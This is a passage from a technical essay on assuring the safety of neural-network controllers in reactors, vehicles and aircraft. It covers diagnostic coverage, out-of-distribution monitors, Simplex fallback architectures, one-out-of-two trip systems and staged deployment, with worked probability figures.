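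Self-tests reduce the number of faults that stay hidden. *Diagnostic coverage*, or DC, is the share of dangerous failures that they detect in time. Only the remaining share, 1 − DC, has to wait for the full test, so

average pfd ≈ λ(1 − DC)*T*/2.

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, coverage of 90% and one full test a year (8,760 hours), this is

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴.

Without self-tests the figure would be 4.4 × 10⁻³. They move the channel from the SIL 2 band to the SIL 3 band.

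The formula assumes that the full test finds every fault. *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from the equipment maker Yokogawa, adds a term for faults that the full test misses, which stay in the system for its whole life. If the yearly test finds 90% of the hidden faults and the channel runs for 20 years, the average pfd rises to about 1.3 × 10⁻³, and the 10% that the test misses account for more than two thirds of that.

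### Wrong answers from healthy hardware

A network's wrong answers are like faults that no test finds, except that they are present from the first day. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* separates two ideas that share a name. The average pfd in IEC 61508 is about how often equipment is out of action, and it mainly concerns hardware. The pfd of software that acts on demand is a constant chance of failure at each demand, however many demands there have been. If *q* is the chance that B gives a wrong answer while its processor works perfectly, then for small values

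B's pfd ≈ λ(1 − DC)*T*/2 + *q*.

Better self-tests and more frequent full tests reduce the first term but leave *q* unchanged.

Both terms have to fit within the 3 × 10⁻⁴ that remains for B after the sensors, relay and rods. A processor with the figures above would exceed that on its own. Monthly full tests would reduce its share to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ and leave 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ for wrong answers. Showing with 99% confidence that the probability of a wrong answer is within that limit would take about 17,500 simulated demands without a failure, and self-testing could not replace any of them.

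*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses the term *silent failure* for a confident but wrong output with no crash or error code. If B outputs "do not trip" while the coolant overheats, it still passes every hardware self-test, because its memory is intact, its processor multiplied correctly and its program finished on time.

Comparing duplicate channels doesn't detect B's wrong answers either. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a reference coverage of at least 99% for a design whose duplicated inputs check each other. Comparing two copies of B with the same weights would reveal a broken processor, but both copies would give the same wrong answers.

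Some of the old diagnostic evidence carries over. A circuit that checks the relay's coil detects the same faults whichever controller sends the command. If B runs on a type of computer that the plant already uses, the operator can reuse that computer's failure rates and the coverage of its memory tests, provided the program uses the hardware in a similar way.

The sensors are less straightforward because coverage counts only dangerous failures, and a new controller can change which failures are dangerous. Suppose a comparison of the three temperature sensors detects 90 of the 100 sensor faults that could stop A from tripping. B is also sensitive to small drifts that never affected A, which adds 50 dangerous faults that are too small for the comparison to detect. Coverage falls from 90% to 60% (90 of 150), even though the sensors and the test are the same.

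For ordinary software, engineers make up for the lack of self-tests with rigorous development methods. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that these methods are not enough for a learned model, because its design determines only how it learns, not what it learns. Researchers have therefore looked for monitors that can detect a network's errors while it runs.

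### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The monitor that needs the least computation uses a number the network already produces. A network that chooses between answers gives each one a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The monitor rejects the network's answer if the largest of these numbers, the *confidence score*, is too low.

The same flaw can make a network both wrong and confident. The small network in the previous section relied mostly on flow, so it gave a score of only 0.4 when the coolant overheated at full flow. It gives the same score to a harmless event in which the scaled temperature rise and loss of flow are both 0.4. A monitor that uses only the score therefore cannot distinguish the emergency from the harmless event.

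A detector that reads the inputs could detect that the temperature rise and the loss of flow have never been so far apart. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs instead use the network's uncertainty, or measure how far its internal values are from those it produced in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both approaches mistake other properties for unfamiliarity, since a familiar input can be hard to classify and an unfamiliar one can produce ordinary internal values. They found that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs did not remove the problem. Methods that estimate how probable an input is also have limits.

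Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would be an imperfect safety monitor. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, compared the job these detectors do with the job a safety monitor needs to do. If *f*(*x*) is the network's answer to input *x* and Ω(*x*) is the right answer, an ideal monitor rejects *x* exactly when *f*(*x*) ≠ Ω(*x*). An ideal detector rejects *x* when it is unlike the training data. The two differ in two of the four possible cases:

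| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Detector accepts | Detector accepts the error |
| Unfamiliar input | Detector raises a false alarm | Detector catches the error |

Guérin and colleagues tested how well rejecting unfamiliar images catches an image classifier's errors, using 54 combinations of networks and image sets. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector by rejecting exactly those. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more when the images were altered, for instance by brightening them, or designed to mislead the network. It also rejected many images that the network classified correctly. For example, one network was right on 80.4% of images brightened by a factor of two, compared with 93.7% of ordinary images.

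The 7% could be far too low for real use, because it depends on the share of unfamiliar images. For example, a network might be wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. If half the images are new, a detector that perfectly identifies new objects misses about 6% of the network's errors. If one in a hundred is new, it misses 86%, because most of the errors then occur on familiar images.

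### Limits on learning to detect the unfamiliar

Real detectors are imperfect, and there are mathematical reasons to expect this. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs after seeing only familiar ones. They call a class of problems learnable if, for every problem in the class, the algorithm's average error approaches the lowest error possible for the chosen type of classifier as the training data grow.

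No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar events for all possible problems. One obstacle is that a familiar event and an unfamiliar one can produce the same readings. The best response to those readings then depends on how common the unfamiliar event is, and the algorithm cannot estimate this from training data that contain no unfamiliar events.

Even without overlap, the task is learnable by ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. B technically meets the first condition because its sensors produce digital readings. But six 12-bit readings can combine in about 5 × 10²¹ ways, and the theorem guarantees success only as the amount of training data grows without limit.

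Fang and colleagues showed that a suitable network can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if every one of them is at least some fixed distance from all the familiar ones. A detector for B could therefore plausibly learn to reject a flow reading that no working pump could produce. A half-closed valve is much harder to detect if its early readings resemble those of a harmless change in power, and Fang and colleagues leave open when such cases are learnable. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) extends the theory to fit the measures researchers normally use to compare detectors, and proves impossibility theorems for that version.

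### What three monitors caught on a runway

Some of these limits show up in a recent aviation experiment. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft and surrounded it with three monitors:

- One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach.
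- One measured four properties of the image, such as brightness, and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training images.
- One compared the network's internal values with those from its correct detections in training.

They tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had never seen. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The rates they report lead to these percentages:

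| Monitor | Errors caught | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| Image properties | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| Internal values | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| All three | 48.0% | 40.8% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch a share of the errors equal to the share of images it rejected. Only the monitor of internal values did much better than that. With all three monitors running, the network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted.

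Dario and colleagues also degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. The monitor of image properties did well on some of these tests, but often by rejecting too many images. Under medium or strong defocus blur, it caught every error by rejecting every image. The monitor of internal values caught only about 6% of the errors under the strongest noise, perhaps because the noise disturbed the network whose values it was reading.

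The monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones may exist. Dario and colleagues nevertheless judge that systems with such monitors are not available often enough for safety-critical use. The obvious safe response to a rejected input is to trip the reactor, but a reactor can tolerate very few false alarms. If B makes a decision every second, one false alarm per million decisions would shut the reactor down about 31 times a year.

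### Checking the output against written rules

A monitor can check the network's behaviour against rules that engineers have written, instead of learning what errors look like. Yang and Wang did this for a network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Their rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of video frames. Software turned the rule into a small program that used less than 0.1% of the processor time the network needed.

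In 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times, and the monitor detected 29 of those failures. In one of them, glare hid a pedestrian from the network for 12 frames, and the monitor flagged the disappearance because it had been tracking the pedestrian at close range. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, from which Yang and Wang correctly calculate a 95% upper limit of 3.6% on the true rate per scenario.

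They do not apply the same caution to the 29 out of 31. At 95% confidence, this result supports only a claim that coverage is at least about 81%, which is lower than the observed 93.5%. The test also favoured the monitor, because the researchers defined a failure as a violation of the rule the monitor was built to check.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that error. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a pedestrian must never be labelled a statue, but a monitor that reads only the network's output cannot detect when an object labelled a statue is actually a pedestrian. It would need another source of information, such as a laser sensor.

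### How many failures it takes to prove coverage

Coverage is a proportion of failures, so engineers can measure it only by observing failures. If the true coverage is *c*, the chance that the monitor catches *n* independent failures in a row is *c*ⁿ. To claim coverage of at least *c* with 95% confidence, engineers need enough failures to make this chance 5% or less:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *c*.

| Coverage to be shown | Failures needed if the monitor catches all | Failures needed if it misses one |
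|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The 14 failures have to be failures of the controller. If B fails once in a thousand demands, engineers would need about 14,000 simulated demands to see 14 failures, and about 299,000 to see 299.

A controller with a pfd of 10⁻³ and a monitor with 99% coverage together have a pfd of 10⁻⁵. Showing this directly with 95% confidence, by testing the two as one system, takes ln 20/10⁻⁵, or about 300,000 demands without a failure. Measuring the coverage separately doesn't reduce the number of demands needed if the controller's failures have to occur naturally.

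Engineers can deliberately cause hardware failures by disconnecting a wire or changing a bit in memory. They can also search a simulator for inputs on which a neural network fails. But the monitor may catch the failures found by this search more easily than those that occur in service, in which case the measured coverage is too high.

Terrosi and colleagues argue that a safety monitor's coverage depends on the controller. They therefore call it an "illusory" solution to measure the coverage thoroughly once and then multiply the uncovered share by the failure rate of each new controller. Engineers might hope to save work this way because a monitor is usually much simpler than the controller.

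### A monitor that lost coverage as its controller improved

Their driving experiment, whose crash rates in heavy traffic appeared earlier, was designed to show this. One network, trained by trial and error, controlled the car's steering and brakes from camera images. The monitor had no learned parts and used an obstacle's distance and relative speed to decide when to brake.

To create the 2,400 scenarios, the researchers ran each of 150 trips through a simulated town four times at each of four traffic levels, with different random events each time.

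When the researchers replayed a drive with the monitor, they let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because earlier braking would have changed the drive and the car might never have met the same hazard. They counted earlier alerts as false alarms. Coverage is the share of crashes that the braking prevented.

At the default level, with 15 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, the results were:

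| Version of the network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km, network alone | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Crashes per km, with monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |

The fifth version alone crashed 42% less often than the second. With the monitor, it crashed slightly more often. The pattern was the same at every level of traffic:

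| Traffic | Coverage, version 2 | Coverage, version 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

The difference in crashes at the default level is small enough to be chance. Coverage fell by 14 to 19 percentage points at all four levels, which is much less likely to be chance.

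An engineer who measured the coverage with the second version and reused it for the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels. The actual average was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

With the monitor active, the fifth version crashed less often than the first at every level, so training did not harm safety overall. The monitor reduced the crash rate of every version. The second version happened to suit the monitor particularly well because emergency braking could correct most of its mistakes.

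In the experiment, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them, whereas on a real road an unnecessary emergency stop can lead to a rear-end collision. False alarms were frequent. With the fifth version, they occurred in 0.6% of the moments when the default scenarios called for no intervention, which is one about every 17 seconds on average if the researchers counted every time step, at ten steps a second. All five versions also came from one training run, so it is unknown how often another run would produce the same pattern.

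### Training on the cases the monitor catches

Engineers often use a monitor's alerts to improve the controller. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* states that retraining on data that a monitor has flagged as unsafe will make the system safer in the long run. Yang and Wang also recommend this retraining. Terrosi and colleagues are less sure, and ask whether training on alerts would further reduce the monitor's coverage.

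Retraining a controller on the failures its monitor catches would probably lower the monitor's coverage, but lower coverage does not always make the system less safe. Suppose a controller fails on 100 demands out of 10,000, and the monitor catches 95 of those failures. Retraining on the 95 corrects 90 of them and changes nothing else. The controller now fails on ten demands, and the monitor catches five of those failures. Coverage has dropped from 95% to 50%, but the system still fails on the same five demands as before.

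The harm comes from new failures that the monitor cannot catch. If the retraining had also introduced three such failures, the controller would have had 13 failures instead of 100, but the system as a whole would have had eight instead of five. A team that looked only at the controller's test score would see a large improvement and miss that the system had become worse.

### Reusing a coverage figure with another controller

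Coverage depends on the controller because it is an average over the controller's failures. Divide the failures into types, and let *q*ᵢ be the chance that a demand produces a failure of type *i*, and *c*ᵢ the share of that type that the monitor catches. The coverage is then

*c* = Σ *q*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *q*ᵢ.

The monitor and the plant determine each *c*ᵢ, and the controller determines each *q*ᵢ, so a new controller changes *c* even if the monitor stays the same.

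Suppose a new version halves a controller's failure rate from 10⁻² to 5 × 10⁻³ per demand, while the monitor's coverage falls from 95% to 85%. The whole system then fails at a rate of

10⁻² × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ before the change, and

5 × 10⁻³ × 0.15 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ after it.

The system's failure rate is 50% higher with the new controller, even though the controller itself is better. The monitor would have needed 90% coverage to keep the system's rate unchanged. Reusing the old coverage figure of 95% would have given a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, a third of the true rate.

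A figure measured with one controller is therefore not valid on its own for another, whether that is a replacement or a retrained network. Guérin and colleagues make the same point about the ideal monitor, which rejects exactly the inputs that a particular network gets wrong and so changes whenever the weights do. The same limit applies to recent monitors with a stronger mathematical basis. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), a monitor checks whether a robot arm's movements still agree with a learned version of the barrier function described earlier, and locks the arm's brakes if they do not. It raised no alarm in any fault-free run, but according to the paper it depends on the controller and the barrier together.

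Earlier evidence about self-diagnostics can be reused mainly for hardware fault coverage, because those faults come from the parts, not the weights. To cover wrong answers from the learned controller, an operator would need one of three further arguments.

If the new controller fails only in cases where the old one also failed, the coverage figure may still fall, as in the retraining example, but the system with the monitor cannot become worse.

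If the mix of failures has changed but no type makes up more than *w* times its former share of the total, the share that the monitor misses is at most *w* times what it was. In the example above, that share rose from 5% to 15%, so *w* was at least 3. Finding *w* requires a record of the new controller's failures by type, and a reliable controller has few failures to record.

The operator can also use the lowest *c*ᵢ instead of the average. If the monitor catches at least 90% of every type of failure, its coverage is at least 90% with any controller. This is hard to show for a monitor trained on one network's mistakes, but easier for one that measures the danger directly, without relying on the network. For an overheating reactor, such a monitor would read the coolant temperature and trip above a fixed limit, as A already does.

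## Keeping the old system in service beside the new one

The operator can also keep A in service and give B its own connection to the relay, so that either system can drop the rods. Engineers call this arrangement *one-out-of-two*. The reactor then misses a trip only if both systems fail, so B no longer has to be as good as A.

### Two trips in parallel

Every demand on which the pair fails is one on which A fails too. The subset argument for unconditional improvement therefore applies, and

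pfd_pair ≤ pfd_A.

If A's safety case supports 10⁻³, the pair also meets 10⁻³, even if B has never passed a test. If B had replaced A, it would have needed about 15,350 failure-free demands. Nearly everything in A's files stays valid because A is still doing the same job.

This holds only if B does not disturb A's sensor readings or power supply and has no way to block a trip. B can still trip earlier in a fast event, but the operator loses the benefit of B keeping the plant running through a harmless one, because A will trip anyway.

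Linking the channels so that B can overrule A in those harmless events can be dangerous, though engineers may be tempted to do it. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an example from an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two engines stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that seemed healthier was in charge, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added that condition to avoid false alarms.

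### Multiplying by the chance of a fault

The bound pfd_A ignores any protection B provides. Multiplying the two pfds usually gives too low a figure for the chance that both systems fail, because some demands are hard for both. Suppose one demand in a hundred is hard, and each system fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on no others. Each then has a pfd of 10⁻³, and the product is 10⁻⁶. Even if the systems fail independently on hard demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all demands, a hundred times more than the product.

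Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is legitimate. One system must be so simple that it may have no faults at all, like the hard-wired backup at Sizewell B, which prompted the idea. As before, θ is the probability that A is faultless. The argument has four steps:

1. The pair fails only if both A and B fail.
2. A can fail only if it has a fault.
3. To be cautious, assume that a faulty A fails every time B does.
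4. A either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand. If the assessor knows B's pfd, learning that A has a fault does not change the chance that B fails on the next demand.

It follows that

pfd_pair ≤ pfd_B × (1 − θ).

If B's pfd is 10⁻² and there is one chance in a hundred that A has a fault, the pair's pfd is at most 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴. Showing a pfd of 10⁻² with 99% confidence takes about 460 failure-free demands, while showing 10⁻⁴ directly would take about 46,000. Confidence that A is faultless, which made it harder to believe that B was no worse when B was to replace A, supports a lower pfd for the pair when both are in service.

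The result has several conditions. The two systems may share a cause of failure, such as a sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for this and assume that the pair always fails when such a cause exists:

pfd_pair ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × pfd_B × (1 − θ).

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, which is also the lowest figure that British nuclear assessors recommend claiming for common causes. In the example, this raises the bound to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, uses 10⁻³ for both factors and gets about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. *C* makes up more than nine tenths of that, so improving either system further would barely lower the bound.

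In the imaginary reactor, A and B share the temperature sensors, the relay and the rods, which contribute 7 × 10⁻⁴. The pair's total would be about 8 × 10⁻⁴, only a little better than A alone. For the pair to do much better, B would need its own sensors and its own way to stop the reactor, such as releasing a substance that absorbs neutrons.

The assessor's doubts about the two systems may also be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks that pfd_B and 1 − θ are either both 0.0199 or both 0.0001, with equal probability. Each averages 0.01, but their product averages about 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the product of the averages. Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come only from shared causes, and rely on a generous *C* to cover them. They also cite a later result by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't need this assumption, and sum it up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who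 is 95% confident that pfd_B is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that 1 − θ is, can be 85% confident that the pair's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

The hardest number to justify is 1 − θ, the probability that A has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for simple, formally verified software, but concede that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. If the operator is adding B because A is known to miss some fast events, then A has a fault, so θ is zero and the bound is just pfd_B.

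Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the condition from perfect to "quasi-perfect", meaning A's pfd is so small that it makes no practical difference. That would help if A's only faults were extremely rare. If neither system can meet even this condition, the assessor must still estimate how often both fail together. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, found that this is as hard to assess for a main program with a checker as for two equal programs, and that designs with a checker pose subtler problems.

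### What the second system costs

Either system can now shut the reactor down by mistake. A missed trip requires a demand, which comes about once a year, but a false trip can happen at any moment. In the imaginary reactor, even if B never missed a trip, it could prevent only the missed trips caused by A's comparators, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. If B adds one false trip a year, it is worth having only if a missed trip does more than 3,300 times as much harm as a false one. That may well be true of a reactor. If B wrongly trips the reactor on one decision in a million, it adds 31 false trips a year, and the ratio would have to exceed 100,000.

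In an aircraft, a false alarm can be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. While the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor was designed to treat such readings as implausible and as a sign that a data connection had failed, so it reset the connection, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank. The monitor worked as specified, but the specification was wrong because roll rates that high were possible.

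The plant must also maintain the old system. If it tests that system half as often because the new one is there too, hidden hardware faults contribute twice as much to the old system's probability of failure on demand. Spare parts for a thirty-year-old comparator may be hard to find, and a modern substitute is a change that needs its own assessment.

### Fallback controllers

A parallel trip works because shutting down is always safe. A car or an aircraft needs continuous control, so the old system has to take over while the vehicle is moving. In the *Simplex architecture*, an unproven controller normally has control and a verified one stands by. This is a form of *runtime assurance*, which uses checks during operation to keep an unproven component safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapts the design for neural networks.

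At each step, the learned controller B proposes an action. A small decision program works out where that action would lead. If the verified controller A could still keep the system safe from there, B's action goes ahead. Otherwise A takes over. The states from which A can keep the system safe form the *recoverable region*, *R*. Engineers have to prove three things about it:

- *R* contains no unsafe state.
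- If the system is in *R* and A acts, the next state is also in *R*.
- The decision program switches to A whenever B's proposed action would lead outside *R*.

If the system starts in *R*, it stays in *R* at every step, whichever controller acts, so it never becomes unsafe. The proof holds for any B, even one whose training failed.

Phan and colleagues illustrate this with a rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as possible. From speed *v*, with maximum deceleration *a*, it stops within a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Suppose it is travelling at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and is 11.2 metres from a wall. The controllers act every tenth of a second.

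If B proposes to hold the speed, the rover will be 10.2 metres from the wall after one step and will need 10 metres to stop, so the decision program allows it. If B proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the rover will be 10.19 metres from the wall and will need 10.4 metres to stop, so the decision program rejects the action and A brakes.

The program can simulate one step to find the next state, as here, or calculate every state the system could reach in that time. A cruder method is to shrink *R* by the furthest the system could move in one step and switch at the edge of the smaller region.

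The proof depends on an accurate model of the rover. If a wet floor halves the braking force, a rover travelling at 10 metres per second, 10.2 metres from the wall, will hit it at 7 metres per second, although the calculation puts it safely inside *R*. Phan and colleagues also assume that both controllers know the full state of the system. The most useful old evidence is therefore about the brakes and sensors. Years of safe service do not by themselves show where A's recoverable region ends.

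In the original Simplex design, once A takes over, it stays in control permanently. Phan and colleagues let B resume control when a simulation shows that B would not trigger another switch soon, or when the system is far enough from the boundary. While A is in control, B runs in shadow mode and a training program corrects it. The safety proof still holds after this retraining because it does not depend on B's weights, but B's earlier performance record no longer applies. TR 5469 would also rule out such training for a controller inside a safety function.

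How the learned controller was trained affects how often the old system has to step in. In a pendulum-balancing test, Phan and colleagues trained some networks with the fallback replacing each unrecoverable action, and the networks learned from the replacement. These networks proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Networks penalized for such actions during training never proposed one.

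According to Littlewood and Rushby, the aviation guidelines current in 2012 suggested that a level C main system and a level A monitor could together count as level A. Researchers have fitted machine learning into the conventional certification process only up to level C, so a learned controller with a conventional monitor might be certifiable for more critical functions than it would be alone. The monitor would still have to be demonstrably sound, and the fallback would have to be good enough to land the aircraft.

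### Demands that the new controller creates

A's pfd of 10⁻³ is an average over all the demands it used to receive. Suppose B correctly handles 99% of those demands, and all of A's failures are among the other 1%. A then fails on one in ten of the demands that B fails on. The pair's pfd is still 10⁻³, so the parallel argument still holds. But multiplying B's pfd of 10⁻² by A's old 10⁻³ would give 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times too low.

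The parallel argument fails if the new system changes which demands occur. Two reactor trip systems that only monitor the plant leave the demands unchanged, unless the operator starts running the reactor hotter. A learned driver does change them. If an emergency brake has worked well with human drivers, its record comes from responding to human mistakes, whereas a network may approach a parked lorry at a speed and angle that few people would choose. That record no longer gives the brake's probability of failure on demand (pfd). This is why the monitor in the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues could lose coverage even though it hadn't changed.

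A fallback with a proven recoverable region depends less on how the learned controller behaves, because the proof covers every state in the region, however the system got there. A fallback that has only a service record needs new tests with the learned controller operating the system.

If A also stays in service and B trips early in most events, the temperature will rarely reach A's setpoint, so another thirty years without trouble would add little to the evidence about A.

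### Letting early use support wider use

An operator can start with B in shadow mode, which exposes nobody to its mistakes. But shadow running cannot show what would follow from B's own actions, and eventually someone has to give B control. The usual approach is to start on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how quickly use of B can expand.

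They ask a more modest question than whether the pfd is below some very small number. Given a certain amount of operation without an accident, how much more can follow before the chance of one exceeds an agreed limit? The assessor needs only one prior belief, the probability that the system is faultless. Conservative Bayesian inference supplies the worst case for everything else. The answer is a multiple, *k*, of the operation so far:

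| Further operation allowed, as a multiple of past operation | Prior belief needed for 90% confidence in no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.04 | 0.9% | 7.1% | 53% |

For long predictions, the confidence comes almost entirely from the prior belief. For short ones, the record does most of the work.

Nobody expects a self-driving car to be faultless, so Bishop and colleagues use an approximation in their example of a test fleet. The developer is 80% confident that the car causes at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. Each test car covers 10,000 kilometres a month. A car that good has only a 1% chance of an accident in 100 months of driving, so for that long it behaves almost like a faultless one. The developer requires 90% confidence in no accident, which gives *k* = 3:

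| Month | Cars | Total driven so far, in car-months | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the 39 car-months last for 4.3 months.

In the first month there is no earlier record to rely on, and the developer started out only 80% confident, so the worst-case chance of an accident that month is about 20%. Over all 100 car-months, the worst-case chance of at least one accident is only slightly higher, at about 21%. Releasing all the cars at once would not raise that limit. But if the design is bad, it is better to find out with one car on the road than with a hundred, which could have many accidents before anyone stopped them.

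Adding vehicles uses up the allowance quickly. In another of their examples, five vehicles in a controlled environment, such as a mine, run for two years without an accident. With *k* = 5, the record supports another ten years for those five. If a factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the same allowance lasts about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the period at 15.4 months or more, which gives the managers more time to react.

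The method can also be applied to the reactor by counting B's 2,000 simulated demands as past operation. The next 80 real demands are then 0.04 times that number. An assessor who started with a 7.1% belief that B was faultless could be 95% confident that B would not miss any of the 80, the same confidence as for a system with a known pfd of about 6 × 10⁻⁴. Starting with a belief that B's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ would give almost the same confidence. The method doesn't help an assessor who gives no credence to either possibility, and it requires the simulated demands to match the real ones.

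A single accident invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system is not faultless. Bishop and colleagues think this is appropriate early in operation. If the target is one serious accident in 10⁸ kilometres, an accident in the first 10⁵ is a strong sign that something is wrong. Later, the method no longer works, because even a fleet that meets the target will have accidents.

### Adding up miles from different releases

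The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. If the developer retrains the car's network after the third month, the new version has no driving record, so the count falls from 13 car-months to zero and the fleet should strictly go back to one car. A developer who retrains every month would never get past the first stage. Bishop and colleagues let the developer keep the old count only if they can show convincingly that each change leaves the car at least as safe, which is the no-worse-than claim again and has the same difficulties.

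Chambers (2025) argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that changing any line of code or network parameter invalidates a claim based on safe operating hours. His example was a single bad firewall rule that took down much of the internet in 2019. Terrosi and colleagues describe a clash of cultures between safety engineers, who try to change a critical system as little as possible and document each change, and machine learning, which encourages frequent retraining and produces no documentation that directly helps verify the result.

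Large fleets make the problem easy to overlook. In the exchange that Chambers joined, Derek Jones imagined 100,000 cars, each driving itself for an hour a day at 25 miles an hour on 250 days a year. The fleet would cover 625 million miles a year. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that 275 million miles without a death would give 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as the average American driver. That driver is involved in about one death per 100 million miles. Jones's fleet would cover the 275 million miles in just over five months.

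But if the company releases new software every month, each release covers only 52 million miles. A release twice as dangerous as the average driver would have a 35% chance of going its month without a death. The five-month total would hide such a release, because most of the miles would belong to older software that no longer runs in any car. Pooling the miles assumes that the newest release is at least as safe as the earlier ones, which is what the total is supposed to help prove.

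Strong prior evidence reduces the number of miles needed, but not by enough. According to Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a target of one death per 100 million miles still needs 69 million miles without a death, which is more than one release would cover.

A company that publishes crash figures for its fleet could make them more useful by reporting the miles and crashes for each software release and describing what changed. Readers could then see how much of the total comes from the software now on the road. Pooled figures are still a fair record of how much harm the fleet has done so far.

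### Risk before proof

Under staged introduction, the public shares the road with a system before anyone has shown that it is safe enough. Chambers objects that engineers should build safety into a product with full visibility of how the product behaves, and verify that safety independently, instead of releasing the product and seeing what happens.

Bishop and colleagues reply that for very demanding targets there is no other sure way to get the evidence. No feasible test programme can show a death rate as low as one per 100 million miles before the cars are in wide use. A developer can, however, limit the risk at each stage to a known level that society has agreed to accept. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that airliners in effect already enter service this way. Flight tests might provide a thousand flights, while a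 successful type makes tens of millions. The tests cannot support a prediction for the type's whole life, but together with strong confidence in the software they can support one for the first six months of a small fleet. Experience from those six months then supports a prediction for the next six.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't address who agrees to the risk. The people on the road in the first month bear it, and most of the benefit goes to people who travel years later. Strigini himself listed the ethics of moving risk between current and future users among the questions still to discuss in his exchange with Chambers. The prior belief also matters more than the arithmetic, and the strong prior confidence in airliner software comes from verification methods that do not yet work for neural networks.

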